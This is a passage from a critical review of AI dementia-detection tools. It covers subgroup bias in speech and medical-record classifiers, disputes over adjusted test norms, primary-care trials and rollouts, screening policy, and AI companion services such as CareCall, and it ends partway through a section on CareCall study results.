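*Assessing the Utility of Automated and Pen‐And‐Paper Cognitive Assessment Tools* (Illingworth, Pahar and colleagues, 2026) reports a related comparison with 200 healthy volunteers from the same four community centres. The software was tested under its earlier name, CognoSpeak. The table shows the share of healthy people whom each version correctly identified as healthy.

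| Group | Sound only | Selected word features | Language model reading the transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 86% | 86% | 88% |
| Chinese | 90% | 58% | 56% |
| Somali | 84% | 45% | 51% |
| South Asian, Sheffield | 95% | 51% | 50% |
| South Asian, Bradford | 64% | 56% | 51% |

The paper gives an overall accuracy of 59% for both word-based versions, but that average includes the people who speak only English. Accuracy across the four bilingual groups was about 52%, so these versions wrongly flagged nearly half of the healthy bilingual volunteers. The sound-only version was much more accurate on average, but it still wrongly flagged 36% of the Bradford group.

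All the bilingual volunteers in both studies were healthy, so the studies can measure false alarms in this group but not sensitivity. A program that classified everyone as healthy would have scored 100%. The sound-only version may be fairer, or it may just rarely flag people whose speech is unlike its training data.

### Poverty and medical records

Tools that work from medical records can also perform differently across subgroups. In *Assessing the Impact of Sociodemographic Factors on Artificial Intelligence Models*, Liu, Garg and colleagues trained four standard statistical models at the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota to predict, from five years of diagnosis codes, whether a person would develop dementia in the following year. The data covered 3,041 people in a research study that examined every participant in detail, and 19,572 people from local medical records.

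Each model was scored by its balanced error rate, the average of its miss rate and its false-alarm rate. Random guessing would give 0.5. In the research group, the best model's error rate was 0.28 for people in better-off neighbourhoods and 0.36 for people in poorer ones, as ranked within the state. In the larger group, the rates were 0.25 and 0.26.

The result depends heavily on how researchers define poverty. Liu, Garg and colleagues used both a housing index, which reflects a person's own home, and national and state rankings of neighbourhoods. Of the 652 people with low status on the housing index, only 78 also lived in a neighbourhood that counted as deprived nationally.

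The researchers then added synthetic records until the training data had equal numbers of high- and low-status people. When they balanced the data by housing, the gap measured by housing fell from 8% to 2%, but the gap measured by the national ranking rose from 8% to 25%. (The paper's text gives this last figure as 30%, but its results table has 25%.) When they balanced by the state ranking, the national gap reversed, and poorer people had the lower error rate.

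Some of this is probably noise, because only 129 of the 3,041 people counted as poor on the national ranking and the researchers tested on about 30% of the data. For men in that group, the 95% interval for the best model's error rate ran from 0.17 to 0.88. The study is better evidence that a developer can make a model look fair by choosing a certain definition of poverty than it is of how large the real gap is.

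### Why error rates differ

Some gaps come from a shortage of training examples. PREPARE has few people with graduate degrees, which the Columbia team suggest as a reason for the poor results in that group. Those results are also uncertain because the researchers estimated missing education data from age, gender and language. But a shortage can't explain the results for the oldest group, who make up 35% of the dataset. The researchers point instead to speech that becomes slower and more irregular with age. A model that treated old age as a sign of dementia, the shortcut that Shukla and colleagues measured, would also do badly on healthy people over 80.

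Speech recognition is a separate source of error. In samples from PREPARE, Whisper got 13% of words wrong in English, 35% in Spanish and 86% in Mandarin, though the Mandarin sample had only nine recordings. A classifier that uses the transcripts can wrongly treat these errors as signs of confusion.

However, transcription errors don't explain the gap in Pahar and colleagues' study. Their classifiers used transcripts from NeMo, a speech recogniser from Nvidia, which got about 40% of words wrong for both monolingual and multilingual speakers. Whisper did worse with Somali speakers, getting 60% of their words wrong. Illingworth and colleagues used Whisper's transcripts, and one of their word-based versions did worst on the Somali group, so transcription errors may have contributed to that result.

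Test content can also favour people with a particular upbringing or education. In the CognoMemory study, gaps appeared on questions about recent news and schooldays, on tasks such as listing words, and on reading aloud. On the news and school questions, people with dementia tended to name places, healthy people also named British prime ministers, and South Asian speakers named Pakistan and Lahore. A classifier that relies on word counts could mistake a healthy person's mention of their home town for a sign of dementia. The researchers didn't test this explanation directly.

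A common task asks for as many words as possible beginning with P. Somali and Arabic have no "p" sound, and one volunteer in Illingworth and colleagues' study answered "Book, bravo, bank, bye, balloon, pants". An examiner or a program that followed the scoring rules would accept only "pants". Volunteers with better English named more animals, but English ability was only weakly linked to how many supermarket items they named. A developer could therefore reduce the language gap in scores by changing the question, without collecting more data.

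Test norms can also be wrong for a group. Norms are the typical scores of a reference sample, which examiners use to decide whether a result is unusually low. If the sample was mostly white and tested in its first language, healthy people from other groups may look impaired. Unsuitable norms can also hide impairment. The South African study *Generating fair, reliable, and accurate neuropsychological test norms for people with HIV* compared patients with healthy people on 16 measures. Patients did significantly worse on 14 of them with local norms adjusted for demographics, but on only 9 with the test publishers' American norms.

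Models trained on medical records may learn from biased diagnoses. If doctors miss dementia more often in one group, more of that group's patients with dementia enter the training data as healthy. The model then learns to classify similar people as healthy, and an audit that uses the same records counts those errors as correct. This may be one reason the Mayo gap was smaller in ordinary medical records than in the research study, where a committee made the diagnoses, although the study's smaller size could also explain the difference.

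*Fair positive unlabeled learning for predicting undiagnosed Alzheimer's disease* describes a way to reduce this problem. Its model estimates which people without a diagnosis probably have the disease, instead of assuming they are all healthy. It uses separate estimates of how common Alzheimer's is in each racial and ethnic group, so its results depend on those estimates, which come from studies that have gaps too.

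### The same problem in paper tests

Paper tests have subgroup gaps too, so an audit of an AI system should include the test the system would replace. The MoCA wrongly flagged 47.5% of the 200 healthy volunteers in Illingworth and colleagues' study, about the same rate as the word-based AI. Their average age was 50, so undiagnosed dementia can't explain many of these flags.

Two other paper tests wrongly flagged far fewer of the volunteers, 3.5% for the Rowland Universal Dementia Assessment Scale (RUDAS) and 2% for the Multicultural Cognitive Examination. Both avoid tasks that depend on schooling or fluent English, such as repeating sentences and subtracting in sequence. The study had no impaired volunteers, so it doesn't show how many cases these tests would miss.

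If a study uses the MoCA as its reference standard, software that agreed perfectly with the test would repeat all its false alarms. The study could also count the software as wrong for correctly identifying as healthy a Somali speaker whom the MoCA had flagged as impaired.

The A4 study (Anti-Amyloid Treatment in Asymptomatic Alzheimer's), a large American trial, found differences on other tests. It tested a drug in older people who had amyloid in the brain but normal cognition. To qualify, volunteers needed an MMSE score of at least 25, a normal rating on the CDR and a score between 6 and 18 on a story-recall test called Logical Memory. Those who passed then had a brain scan for amyloid. Raman, Quiroz and colleagues (2021) analysed 5,945 volunteers in North America in *Disparities by Race and Ethnicity Among Adults*.

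| Group | Volunteers | Failed a cognitive requirement | Had raised amyloid, of those scanned |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 5,107 | 16% | 32% |
| Hispanic | 261 | 26% | 28% |
| Asian | 112 | 27% | 15% |
| Black | 323 | 31% | 22% |

Years of schooling don't explain all of this. Asian volunteers averaged 16.9 years, against 16.7 for white volunteers. Black, Hispanic and Asian volunteers still had only about half the odds of passing the first visit after the researchers adjusted for age, sex and education. The trial had relaxed its cognitive requirements early in recruitment to reduce such exclusions.

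*Cognitive screening biases in a secondary prevention Alzheimer's disease clinical trial* (Sai, Grill and colleagues, 2026) studied all 6,669 people screened for the trial. The MMSE questions that people got wrong differed by ethnic group and test language. The Free and Cued Selective Reminding Test, a memory test that gives people cues, would have excluded people from different groups at more similar rates than Logical Memory did. If the groups differed only in how many people were impaired, the choice of memory test should have less effect on the differences in exclusion rates.

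That doesn't prove the tests were biased. In a commentary quoted by Physician's Weekly, Manly and co-authors point out that the gap could also come from real differences in impairment or amyloid. The trial can't separate these explanations because it didn't scan the people who failed the cognitive tests.

### The dispute over adjusted scores

One response is to compare people with others like them. The SLUMS already has a lower cut-off for people who didn't finish high school. Examiners can also use norms for a particular age, education level, language or ethnicity, and developers can set a different cut-off for each group in their software.

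Adjusting for these differences can prevent false alarms. When Illingworth and colleagues lowered the MoCA pass mark from 26 to 23, the share of healthy volunteers wrongly flagged fell from 47.5% to 19.5%, and the volunteers' level of English no longer predicted whether they passed. *A world view* cites some studies that found diagnosis may be more accurate when norms include native language, race or ethnicity. Without adjustment, people who left school early or took the test in a second language face more of the fear, cost and stigma of false alarms.

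The argument against adjusting scores is that it can hide signs of disease. *Methodological innovations in studying marginalized populations in research on neurodegeneration and ageing* points out that adjusted norms compare people who have a risk factor with others who share it. If poor schooling both lowers test scores and makes dementia more likely, part of the gap that the adjustment removes is real impairment. A woman whose MoCA score has fallen from 28 to 24 would fail at the standard pass mark but pass at the lower, adjusted one.

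The most contested adjustment is for race. According to *Neuropsychological test performance of former American football players*, a Black person must score lower than a white person to count as impaired under race-based norms. The National Football League used these norms to decide which former players to compensate for brain injuries, but has since dropped them.

Defenders of race-based norms use race as a stand-in for hard-to-measure factors that affect scores, including the quality of a person's schooling. Two people may both have had twelve years of school, but one of them may have attended underfunded segregated schools. *Alzheimer’s Disease and Alzheimer’s Disease-Related Dementias in African Americans* accepts that race-based norms can make diagnosis more precise, but warns that they rest on biological assumptions about race and obscure why scores differ between racial groups. It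 also notes that researchers have struggled to find reliable measures of school quality.

*Beyond the cut-off* accepts adjustments for education that reflect real differences in literacy, schooling or familiarity with tests, provided that researchers try to improve the test first and report how the adjustment affects both missed cases and false alarms. This is a sensible rule, and the Yorkshire study shows why researchers need to report both effects. Lowering the MoCA pass mark clearly reduced false alarms, but the study had no impaired volunteers, so the researchers couldn't count the extra cases the lower mark would miss.

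Adjusting a pass mark for a demographic group may be fair for one decision and unfair for another. In the A4 trial, a lower pass mark would have let more Black volunteers continue, because the trial was enrolling people with normal cognition. In the football settlement, the same kind of adjustment denied people money, because they had to show impairment to receive it. A lower pass mark can also protect someone from losing a driving licence but delay their treatment. Developers who build such an adjustment into software should say which decision it is meant for.

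Clinicians can avoid some of the dispute by using tests that depend less on schooling, or by asking how the person manages in daily life. González, Gonzales and colleagues combined a brief test with a rating of daily function in 7,227 people and concluded that this improved accuracy and reduced bias (*Cognitive screening with functional assessment improves diagnostic accuracy and attenuates bias*).

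### Groups missing from the evidence

When researchers measure a difference in a tool's accuracy between groups, clinics know how the tool is likely to fail. When researchers leave a group out, nobody knows the tool's error rate for that group, and a developer can easily present the lack of a measured difference as evidence of fairness.

The Mayo study's research group had only six Black participants, one of whom developed dementia, and its larger group had 203 out of 19,572. The study therefore supports some conclusions about income and sex but almost none about race. PREPARE has the same weakness because it seldom records race. *A world view* cites a finding that only 36% of neuropsychological studies reported participants' ethnic background and only 20% the language of testing, so readers often can't tell whom a study left out.

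Some people are excluded because they cannot complete the assessment. Pahar and colleagues wanted to include multilingual people with cognitive impairment, but none of those they found had enough English to complete it. A clinic that offered the assessment only in English would also have no result for some of the people most likely to need one. Makers can also exclude people by design, as Cognivue's makers did with people who had trouble reading aloud.

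Every Mandarin speaker in PREPARE has mild cognitive impairment (MCI), so the dataset can't be used to test whether a model can tell impaired Mandarin speakers from healthy ones. This also explains why both models in the Columbia audit labelled every Mandarin speaker correctly, which looks like perfect sensitivity. The researchers retrained the models on another Mandarin collection that includes healthy people. Both then had F1 scores of about 83 out of 100, but the test set had only 19 people, so the margin of error was at least 10 points either way.

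Evidence for the fairness of Digital Clock and Recall, the Linus Health tablet test, is similarly limited. In *The Digital Clock and Recall is More Equitable and Less Biased*, company researchers Toro‐Serey, Jannati and colleagues (2025) compared it with the MMSE in 706 people from the Bio-Hermes study and concluded that it was less biased by ethnicity. About 66 participants were Hispanic, and the participants spoke mainly English and had an average of 15 years of education. Even if the comparison is sound, it therefore provides little evidence about how fair the test is for Spanish speakers who left school at 12.

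## Trials and rollouts in primary care

An accurate tool can still fail to help patients, because the benefit depends on steps that accuracy studies don't measure. After the software flags someone, a doctor has to notice the flag and act on it, and the patient has to agree to further tests. The diagnosis then has to be right and lead to care that helps the patient.

Following the people a tool detects won't show whether the tool helps them. Suppose a tool detects a woman's dementia in 2026, two years before her doctor would have noticed it, and she dies in 2032. She lives for six years after her diagnosis instead of four, even if the earlier diagnosis changed nothing. Comparing a clinic before and after it adopts a tool can also mislead, because a new drug or a news story could prompt more people to ask for a test during the same period.

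In a randomised trial, chance decides which patients or clinics get the tool. The groups should then be alike in other respects, so if the difference between them is too big to be luck, the tool probably caused it. A trial that counts only diagnoses can show whether doctors diagnose more people, but researchers have to measure patients' health, mood or independence to find out whether anyone is better off.

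### The Indiana trial

Boustani and colleagues ran their trial in nine federally qualified health centres that serve low-income neighbourhoods in Indianapolis. The 5,325 patients were 65 or older, just over half were Black, and none had a recorded diagnosis of MCI or dementia.

The researchers randomised whole clinics, partly so that no doctor would have patients in different groups. Three clinics provided usual care. In three others, the Passive Digital Marker estimated each patient's risk of dementia from their health records and sent the doctor a message if the risk was above 59%. The last three used the marker together with the Quick Dementia Rating System, ten multiple-choice questions that patients could answer through an online portal in under three minutes. The messages listed the main reasons for a flag and recommended referral to a specialist brain health centre.

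| | Usual care | Marker only | Marker and questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,724 | 1,300 | 2,301 |
| Tests or scans that could be part of a dementia work-up | 29.0% | 27.8% | 36.7% |
| New diagnosis of MCI or dementia within a year | 12.4% | 10.3% | 15.4% |
| Odds of a diagnosis, relative to usual care | 1 | 0.84 | 1.31 |
| 95% interval for the odds | – | 0.63 to 1.11 | 1.05 to 1.64 |

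The reported 31% rise is in the odds of a new diagnosis, meaning the number of people with one divided by the number without. The share of patients with a new diagnosis rose by about a quarter, or three extra diagnoses per 100 patients. The interval is wide, from half an extra diagnosis per 100 patients to about six.

The marker had no detectable effect by itself, and the trial had no questionnaire-only group, a limitation that Boustani and colleagues acknowledge. The marker may therefore have added nothing to the combination, so the trial is weak evidence for the AI part.

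The questionnaire is also an odd explanation, because only 476 of the 2,301 patients offered it (21%) completed it. The published counts imply that 65 of those 476 (14%) received a diagnosis, compared with 290 of the 1,825 who didn't complete it (16%). The diagnosis rate was therefore higher than in usual care even among patients whose doctors had no questionnaire result. Boustani and colleagues suggest that the questionnaire made doctors trust the marker more, which is possible, but the trial didn't measure trust.

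Another possibility is that the three clinics in the combined group were already readier to diagnose dementia before the trial. The analysis adjusted for patients' age, sex, race and ethnicity, but not for each clinic's earlier diagnosis rate. Boustani and colleagues found that differences between clinics explained less than 1% of the variation in diagnoses, and their interval accounts for those differences. But at these diagnosis rates, even 1% would mean that clinics typically differed by about three percentage points, which is the size of the reported effect. Three clinics per group is also very few for estimating such differences. The trial's protocol, *Digital detection of dementia (D3)*, included a parallel set of clinics in south Florida, and a similar result there would make this explanation much less likely.

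Nobody independently confirmed the diagnoses. The researchers counted any new code for MCI or dementia in a patient's record, so a wrong diagnosis prompted by an alert counted as a success. In the usual-care clinics, 12.4% of patients got a diagnosis within a year. The researchers had expected 6%, and 12.4% is high for people with an average age of 71 and no earlier diagnosis. Some of the codes may record only a doctor's suspicion.

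In the combined group, 844 patients had tests or scans, compared with about 670 expected at the usual-care rate. Staff had to order, carry out and explain the roughly 180 extra work-ups, which produced about 70 extra diagnoses. In *Alzheimer's Disease* (2025), Indiana University School of Medicine described the method as "zero-cost" and said it took no extra physician time. That may be true of producing the flag, but it leaves out the extra work-ups.

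### Linus Health's tests in seven Indiana clinics

Flags help patients only if clinics use the tool. *Feasibility and Acceptability of Implementing a Digital Cognitive Assessment for Alzheimer Disease* (Fowler, Hammers and colleagues, 2025) reports on seven other Indiana clinics that, for a year from June 2022, offered patients aged 65 and over Linus Health's tablet tests, including Digital Clock and Recall. Patients were ineligible if they couldn't see or hear well enough, spoke neither English nor Spanish, or already had a clear result from the past 12 months.

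| Outcome | Visits | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Patient completed a test | 1,808 | 10.8% |
| Patient declined | 3,727 | 22.3% |
| Doctor declined, or the clinic had ruled out that type of visit | 9,232 | 55.3% |
| Nobody approached the patient | 1,865 | 11.2% |
| Patient didn't finish enough of the test for a score | 76 | 0.5% |

In the study by Fowler and colleagues, clinics offered patients a test at about 5,600 visits, and patients refused at two thirds of them. Fowler and colleagues write that patients refused only 22% of the time when offered a test, but the 22% is a share of all eligible visits, and at most of those nobody offered one. The researchers had aimed for at least half of the approached patients to agree to and complete a test, and the clinics fell well short. The conclusion that the tests are "feasible" in primary care depends on the researchers' caveat that clinics would need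 more resources and different routines.

Test completion varied far more by clinic than by patient characteristics. At one clinic, 39% of patients completed a test, while at another fewer than 1% did. Each clinic decided which visits were suitable and who would offer the test, and some offered it only at annual check-ups. Conditions were otherwise favourable, since the project paid for the test and research staff were in the clinics throughout.

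Of the 1,722 people who completed a test, 236 had an impaired result, 628 were borderline and 96 got no usable score. After an impaired result, doctors referred 63% of patients to a specially trained nurse, whom the project had added because clinicians wanted help with follow-up. They ordered a head or neck scan for 17% and referred 12% to neurology. Within 90 days, these 236 patients received five new diagnoses of dementia and 12 of MCI. The 628 borderline patients received 13 diagnoses.

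About 7% of impaired results led to a diagnosis within 90 days. Many of the flags may have been false, doctors may not have followed up true ones, or patients may still have been waiting for a specialist when the 90 days ended. Fowler and colleagues had no reference standard for the group, so they couldn't tell which explanations were right. Among the patients who took a test, 26% of Black patients had an impaired result, compared with 10% of white patients. People with impaired results also averaged 12.8 years of education, against 15.1 for those with unimpaired results. Without a reference standard, nobody can say how much of the racial difference reflects real impairment, as in the A4 trial.

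### Smaller studies with keener clinics

Bernstein, Tsoy and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing early detection of cognitive impairment in primary care with the TabCAT-BHA*, studied a tablet test in one family medicine clinic with 21 clinicians and 2,733 eligible patients. Medical assistants gave the test, and the results went straight into the health record. Twenty of the 21 clinicians adopted it, and the odds of diagnosing a cognitive disorder rose by 72% (interval 13% to 162%). Diagnosis rates across the practice stayed higher after research support ended, which is encouraging because tools often fall out of use once research staff leave.

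The published summary mentions no randomised comparison group, so something other than the test may have contributed to the rise. "Adoption" may also require very little use. The protocol for a larger trial of the same test, *Stakeholder-informed pragmatic trial protocol of the TabCAT-BHA*, counts a clinician as an adopter after referring a single patient. The larger trial's main outcome is again the number of recorded diagnoses, with a goal of raising it by 30%. Its researchers will also check 200 patients' records for six steps of a proper work-up, such as looking for reversible causes and involving a care partner. This would at least show whether the diagnoses were based on a reasonable assessment.

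The third rollout, at UMass Memorial Medical Center in Massachusetts, also used Linus Health's tests. Researchers identified 1,469 eligible patients, of whom 150 took part (Doerr, Orwig and colleagues, 2025, *Digital Assessment of Cognitive Health in Outpatient Primary Care*). Of the participants, 98% were white and 74% had a college degree. Participants arrived an hour early for an appointment, and research coordinators took them through the test in a quiet room.

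Seven patients had impaired results, and four of them later received a diagnosis of cognitive impairment. Sixteen of the 143 who scored higher were also diagnosed, so most of the people diagnosed had not been in the impaired category. Doctors saw the results before each visit, so the scores could have influenced the diagnoses. All seven doctors said they would keep using the test, but three reported difficulties: breaking bad news, finding time to discuss results, and worrying about false positives from anxiety, other illnesses or language barriers. Doerr and colleagues call the benefit of a widespread programme "speculative until tested in a randomized trial".

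### What clinicians say they want

The Gerontological Society of America's *Using Digital Cognitive Assessments for Dementia Diagnosis* summarises surveys of the society's members and members of the American Academy of Family Physicians from August and September 2025. More than 95% of respondents in each group were very or somewhat interested in using digital tests. Patient Care Online's *Digital Tools Could Improve Dementia Diagnosis in Primary Care Settings* (2026) reports that only 3% of the family physicians and 13% of the society's members already used them. Most respondents still used paper tests. They named obstacles including poor integration with health records, a lack of clinical guidelines and patients' trouble with the technology.

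The industry-linked Global CEO Initiative on Alzheimer's Disease commissioned the surveys, and clinicians who answer questions about digital tests may be more interested in them than their colleagues are. A doctor who answers "somewhat interested" has also committed to very little. In the seven Indiana clinics, doctors or clinic rules stopped the test at more than half of eligible visits, even though it was free. Doctors may want a digital test in principle but not during an appointment about another condition, such as diabetes.

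### Whether to screen people without symptoms

Running an automatic tool on everyone over 65 is disputed because it means testing people who have no recognised symptoms. Few people object to a doctor assessing a patient who complains of memory loss or whose relative has noticed it.

The US Preventive Services Task Force, whose recommendations help decide which preventive care Americans get free, recommends neither for nor against screening. Its *Cognitive Impairment in Older Adults* (2020) gives screening an "I" grade, which means the evidence is insufficient to weigh benefits against harms. In June 2025, the Task Force published a *Final Research Plan* (2025) for an update, but progress has been slow. The panel had not met for a year when Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. named eight new members in September 2026, according to Reuters' *US Health Secretary Kennedy Jr. adds eight new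 members* (2026).

The UK National Screening Committee again recommended against offering population screening, because there is no accurate and reliable test and treatments are limited (*Minutes published of UK NSC November 2025 meeting*, 2026). The two bodies have read much the same evidence and differ mostly on what to do when evidence is missing. The UK committee won't recommend a national programme until somebody has shown that it works.

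One reason to screen is that many people have undiagnosed dementia or MCI. Early detection could reveal a treatable cause, alert a doctor that a patient may not manage a complicated set of medicines, and give a family time to plan while the patient can still take part. Many patients want to know, including 95% of those in the UMass study, although people who agree to a memory test are likely to be the ones who want the answer. The new drugs lecanemab and donanemab, which remove amyloid from the brain, are for people in the early stages, whom doctors most often miss.

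The case against screening rests partly on how many positive results would be wrong. The Task Force's pooled figures for the MMSE are 89% sensitivity and 90% specificity for dementia, which is better than most of the AI tools achieve. It estimates that 3.2% of Americans aged 65 to 74 have dementia, rising to 9.9% at 75 to 84 and 29.3% from 85. At those rates, about 23% of positive MMSE results would be correct in the youngest group, 49% in the middle group and 79% in the oldest. The real figures would be lower, because some people with dementia already have a diagnosis and wouldn't need screening. Screening for MCI is even more problematic, because between 10% and 40% of people with it return to normal within about four to five years, so even a correct result may identify a condition that goes away.

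The benefits are also unproven. The Task Force found one trial, IU-CHOICE, that compared screening with no screening and followed patients' health. It also took place in Indiana and enrolled 4,005 people. After a year, the screened group had no better quality of life, used health services about as much as the unscreened group, and had done no more advance planning. Screening did not increase diagnoses either. Boustani and colleagues report rates of 3.4% with screening and 3.1% without. But the trial had serious weaknesses. Two thirds of those who screened positive refused further assessment, so most of the people screening might have helped were never assessed, and 42% of the quality-of-life data was missing at 12 months. The trial is therefore better evidence that screening does little without follow-up than that early diagnosis is useless.

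A trial in the Bronx, which Boustani and colleagues also describe, had much better results with people who already had cognitive complaints. A brief test more than tripled the odds that doctors would take a further step, such as ordering a scan or making a diagnosis. People who are already worried may be more willing to follow up a result. If so, a tool might do more good by prompting assessments of people with complaints than by screening everybody.

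The new drugs offer limited support for early diagnosis. The UK committee's evidence review, *Population screening for dementia in adults* (2025), accepts that lecanemab and donanemab slowed decline in trials but concludes that the benefits aren't yet meaningful once safety and cost are counted. One pooled analysis it cites found that drugs of this type made brain swelling on scans nearly eight times as likely. The reviewers found no studies of treatment in people whose MCI was detected through population screening. Their searches ended in 2024, before the Indiana trial, but that trial probably wouldn't have changed their view because it didn't measure whether patients benefited.

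British charities broadly agree with the committee's decision. According to its *Evidence Map on Population Screening for Dementia* (2025), the Alzheimer's Society and Alzheimer's Research UK endorsed the decision but asked the committee to review the evidence every year instead of every three. Others wanted targeted screening, such as for older people in hospital. The Down's Syndrome Association made the strongest case for an exception, because adults with Down's syndrome develop dementia far more often and much younger, and doctors tend to attribute the early signs to the syndrome. The committee replied that its recommendation doesn't cover particular clinical groups and invited separate proposals.

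More trials are under way. *Increasing Dementia Detection in Health Care Systems* (Dublin, Barnes and Ling, 2024) describes three funded by the US National Institute on Aging, including the Indiana trial. In another, eRADAR, an algorithm identifies high-risk patients from their records and the clinic invites them to a "brain health" visit. This addresses a weakness of the Indiana trial, where the alert left a busy doctor to decide what to do next.

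### Harms measured and not measured

The best evidence on distress comes from IU-CHOICE, which found no difference in depression or anxiety between the screened and unscreened groups at one, six or 12 months. This is reassuring about offering people a test, but less informative about telling them they have dementia, because few of the people who screened positive went on to receive a diagnosis and 38% of those assessed for eligibility refused to take part. Among people who know their diagnosis, some studies have found more stress and depression, while others have found no link.

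In the UMass study, eight of 149 patients said the test made them anxious or worried, and one felt sad or depressed. Patients answered those questions before they learned their results, so the figures cover only how they felt about drawing a clock on a tablet. The study did not measure how they felt when they got their results in the doctor's office, which was probably more upsetting.

Boustani and colleagues counted diagnoses, tests and prescriptions but didn't report on patients' mood or quality of life, and Fowler and colleagues didn't measure distress either. Neither study shows how many people received a wrong diagnosis, or what happened to those whom the software wrongly cleared, who may have put off seeking help. None of these trials had outcomes outside medicine, such as losing a driving licence or control of one's money. Even less is known about the effects of digital tests that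 people take repeatedly. NIHR ARC Greater Manchester, a publicly funded research partnership in England, reviewed one platform for tracking cognition and found no evidence on whether screening people with it affects their health.

The Indiana trial also raises a problem of consent. The ethics board waived individual consent for the use of health records, and the marker scored eligible patients in all nine clinics, including the three that provided usual care. A fair comparison required the researchers to withhold the results from doctors in those three, so some patients whom the software marked as probably having dementia were not told, and neither were their doctors.

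## AI companions that watch for decline

AI companions can reach people who don't come to a clinic, and they talk with the same person at home for months. Unlike a single test, these conversations could in principle show how that person usually talks and lives, so that a change would stand out. Companies and local governments already run such services for tens of thousands of older people. The makers say their services detect when something is wrong, which in practice mostly means a skipped meal, a fall or a low mood. Hardly anyone has tested whether they can also detect failing memory.

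### CareCall, from registration to report

CLOVA CareCall is a telephone service from Naver, the South Korean internet company. It began in March 2020 as an automated call that asked people about Covid-19 symptoms. In November 2021 Naver began testing a version for people living alone in Haeundae, a district of Busan, and officially launched it in May 2022. By August 2024, 128 of the country's 229 cities, counties and districts had adopted it, and it had about 30,000 users, according to Asia Business Daily's *Naver's 'AI Check-in Calls' for Elderly Living Alone Adopted by Over Half*.

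A local official registers someone who has agreed to the calls, usually an older or middle-aged person who lives alone, and the software rings them one to three times a week. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Beneficial effect of artificial intelligence care call on memory and depression*, describe calls that last about a minute and a half on average and cover meals, sleep, health, exercise and trips outside. The software sorts each answer into "yes" or "no".

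According to Naver (2022), the early version turned the person's speech into text, picked 20 possible replies from a stock of about 150,000, and scored them for how well they fitted. It generated a new reply only if none of the 20 was suitable. Naver's staff had written about 300 sample conversations, which the company's language model, HyperCLOVA, expanded into about 30,000.

A "Remember" function carries facts from one call to the next. In Naver's example, a user says in February that their back hurts so much they can't get up. A week later the software asks whether they went to the hospital, and in March it asks about the medicine. Naver keeps these notes general, covering daily life and health but leaving out names, addresses and diagnoses.

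Officials see a list of calls that notes any problems with health, sleep, meals or exercise. The software highlights answers that suggest something unusual or urgent. If nobody picks up, it tries again up to three times and then reports the call as missed. The official decides whether to phone or visit the person.

Naver says this allows "early detection of abnormal signs". Asia Business Daily gives an example from the city of Suncheon, where a welfare officer noticed from a call that someone sounded unwell, went to the house and found a person with cirrhosis who needed emergency care. Such cases are a good reason to run the service, but they involve an official noticing an illness. CareCall doesn't score memory or reasoning. Its record also depends on what users say about themselves, such as whether they ate breakfast, so it is least reliable for users whose memory is failing. Naver has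 said it plans to add "dementia prevention conversations", which would need separate evidence.

So far, the evidence comes mostly from users and customers. In a January 2022 survey of 99 people in Haeundae, Naver found that 95% wanted to continue the calls and nine in ten felt comforted by them. A newer study by a Yonsei University centre, published as Naver's *2026 네이버 케어콜 사회적가치 측정* (2026), or "social value measurement", assesses effects such as administrative efficiency, preventive medical visits and feelings of isolation, using public data and a survey of institutions that use CareCall. Institutions can say whether the alerts are useful to them, but they cannot count the problems that the calls missed.

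*Who is left behind?*, a study of AI check-in calls for older adults, found that 11.2% of those who had agreed to the service answered no calls in three months. They were more likely to have low incomes or trouble with everyday activities. Missed calls are one of the service's main warning signs, and the only one for this group. If officials treat these people as dropouts, they will miss some of those most likely to be in difficulty.

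### Other companions and home monitors

ElliQ, from the Israeli company Intuition Robotics, is a tabletop device that starts conversations by itself, suggests activities and gives reminders. New York State's Office for the Aging has given it to hundreds of older residents since 2022, and in 2023 the office reported a 95% reduction in loneliness among them. That figure describes users' feelings and isn't evidence that the device can detect cognitive decline.

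Sunny, from the American start-up NewDays, is for people already diagnosed with MCI or mild dementia. *Could dementia patients benefit from an AI companion?*, a New York Times article from August 2025 carried by The Star, describes how Sunny prompts users to talk about old memories or leads them through exercises, such as remembering certain words and using them in a sentence. Sunny costs $99 a month, and clinicians employed by NewDays oversee the care for a separate fee.

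NewDays claims that Sunny can "delay decline" and cites more than 500 trials and papers. One of them is I-CONECT, a trial in which trained human interviewers held regular video conversations with older people. When the article appeared, NewDays had not studied whether its own program has the same benefits. Its chief executive said he expected similar results but gave no data.

Frank Poulsen, who uses Sunny, was diagnosed with MCI in 2019. His wife likes that Sunny doesn't object when he repeats a story he has forgotten telling. This is good in a companion, but repetition is also one of the signs that WATCH-SS, the tool for clinic visits, tries to count, and relatives are often the first to notice it. Unless the companion passes this information on, the change may go unnoticed for longer.

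BrightPath, from the start-up CloudMind, chats with residents of a few memory care homes through a phone or tablet. It passes on a daily summary of what each person talked about, with an assessment of their mood. If a resident uses a phrase such as "I fell", it tells them to press their call button. The article reports no test of the mood assessments.

A.I.ways Call answers the phone for relatives of people with early dementia who call their families repeatedly. It copies the relative's voice and way of talking, and sends the relative a summary of the patient's psychological state. The advertising agency Daehong developed it with Bobath Memorial Hospital in South Korea. Campaign Asia's *AI answers family calls for dementia patients in South Korea* reports that anxious expressions fell by 70% in a pilot study by Ewha Womans University, and that caregivers felt less stress from repeated calls.

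The 70% figure comes from counting words in conversations, not from an anxiety scale, and the report doesn't compare the summaries with a clinician's view of the same patients. A man who believes he is talking to his daughter may well say fewer anxious things, even if he is anxious an hour later. A relative reading the summary could then conclude that he is doing better than he is. The app tells users that they are talking to an AI, but a person with dementia may forget this by the next call, or even before the current one ends.

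Sensi.ai supplies home-care agencies with audio devices that listen around the clock in a client's home but don't converse with the client. Its software alerts the agency to events such as falls and to changes in the client's condition. The company markets the system as able to detect cognitive changes as well as physical ones, but it doesn't appear to have published any comparison of the alerts with clinical diagnoses.

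*AI Caretaker* (Dhingra and Nichols, 2026) describes an always-on tabletop prototype that processes whatever a person with dementia says. It classifies each utterance as daily activity, taking medicine, an emergency or casual talk, and records the results in a database. The paper aims to show that this is technically feasible. Such a log could show that someone has stopped mentioning their evening tablets, but a person or another piece of software would have to work out why.

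### What the studies measured

The study of CareCall by Kang and colleagues followed 80 people with dementia in one district of Seoul. Their average age was 80, they had about five years of schooling, and most lived alone. They received 63 calls over 31 weeks. Nurses visited before and after to give a 15-point depression questionnaire and three parts of a Korean cognitive test.

The typical depression score fell from 8.5 to 6.0. Of the 34 people whose first score suggested major depressive symptoms, 15 moved into a milder category. The typical memory score rose from 3 to 4 out of 10. Attention and language scores didn't change overall, though attention got worse among the 17 men.

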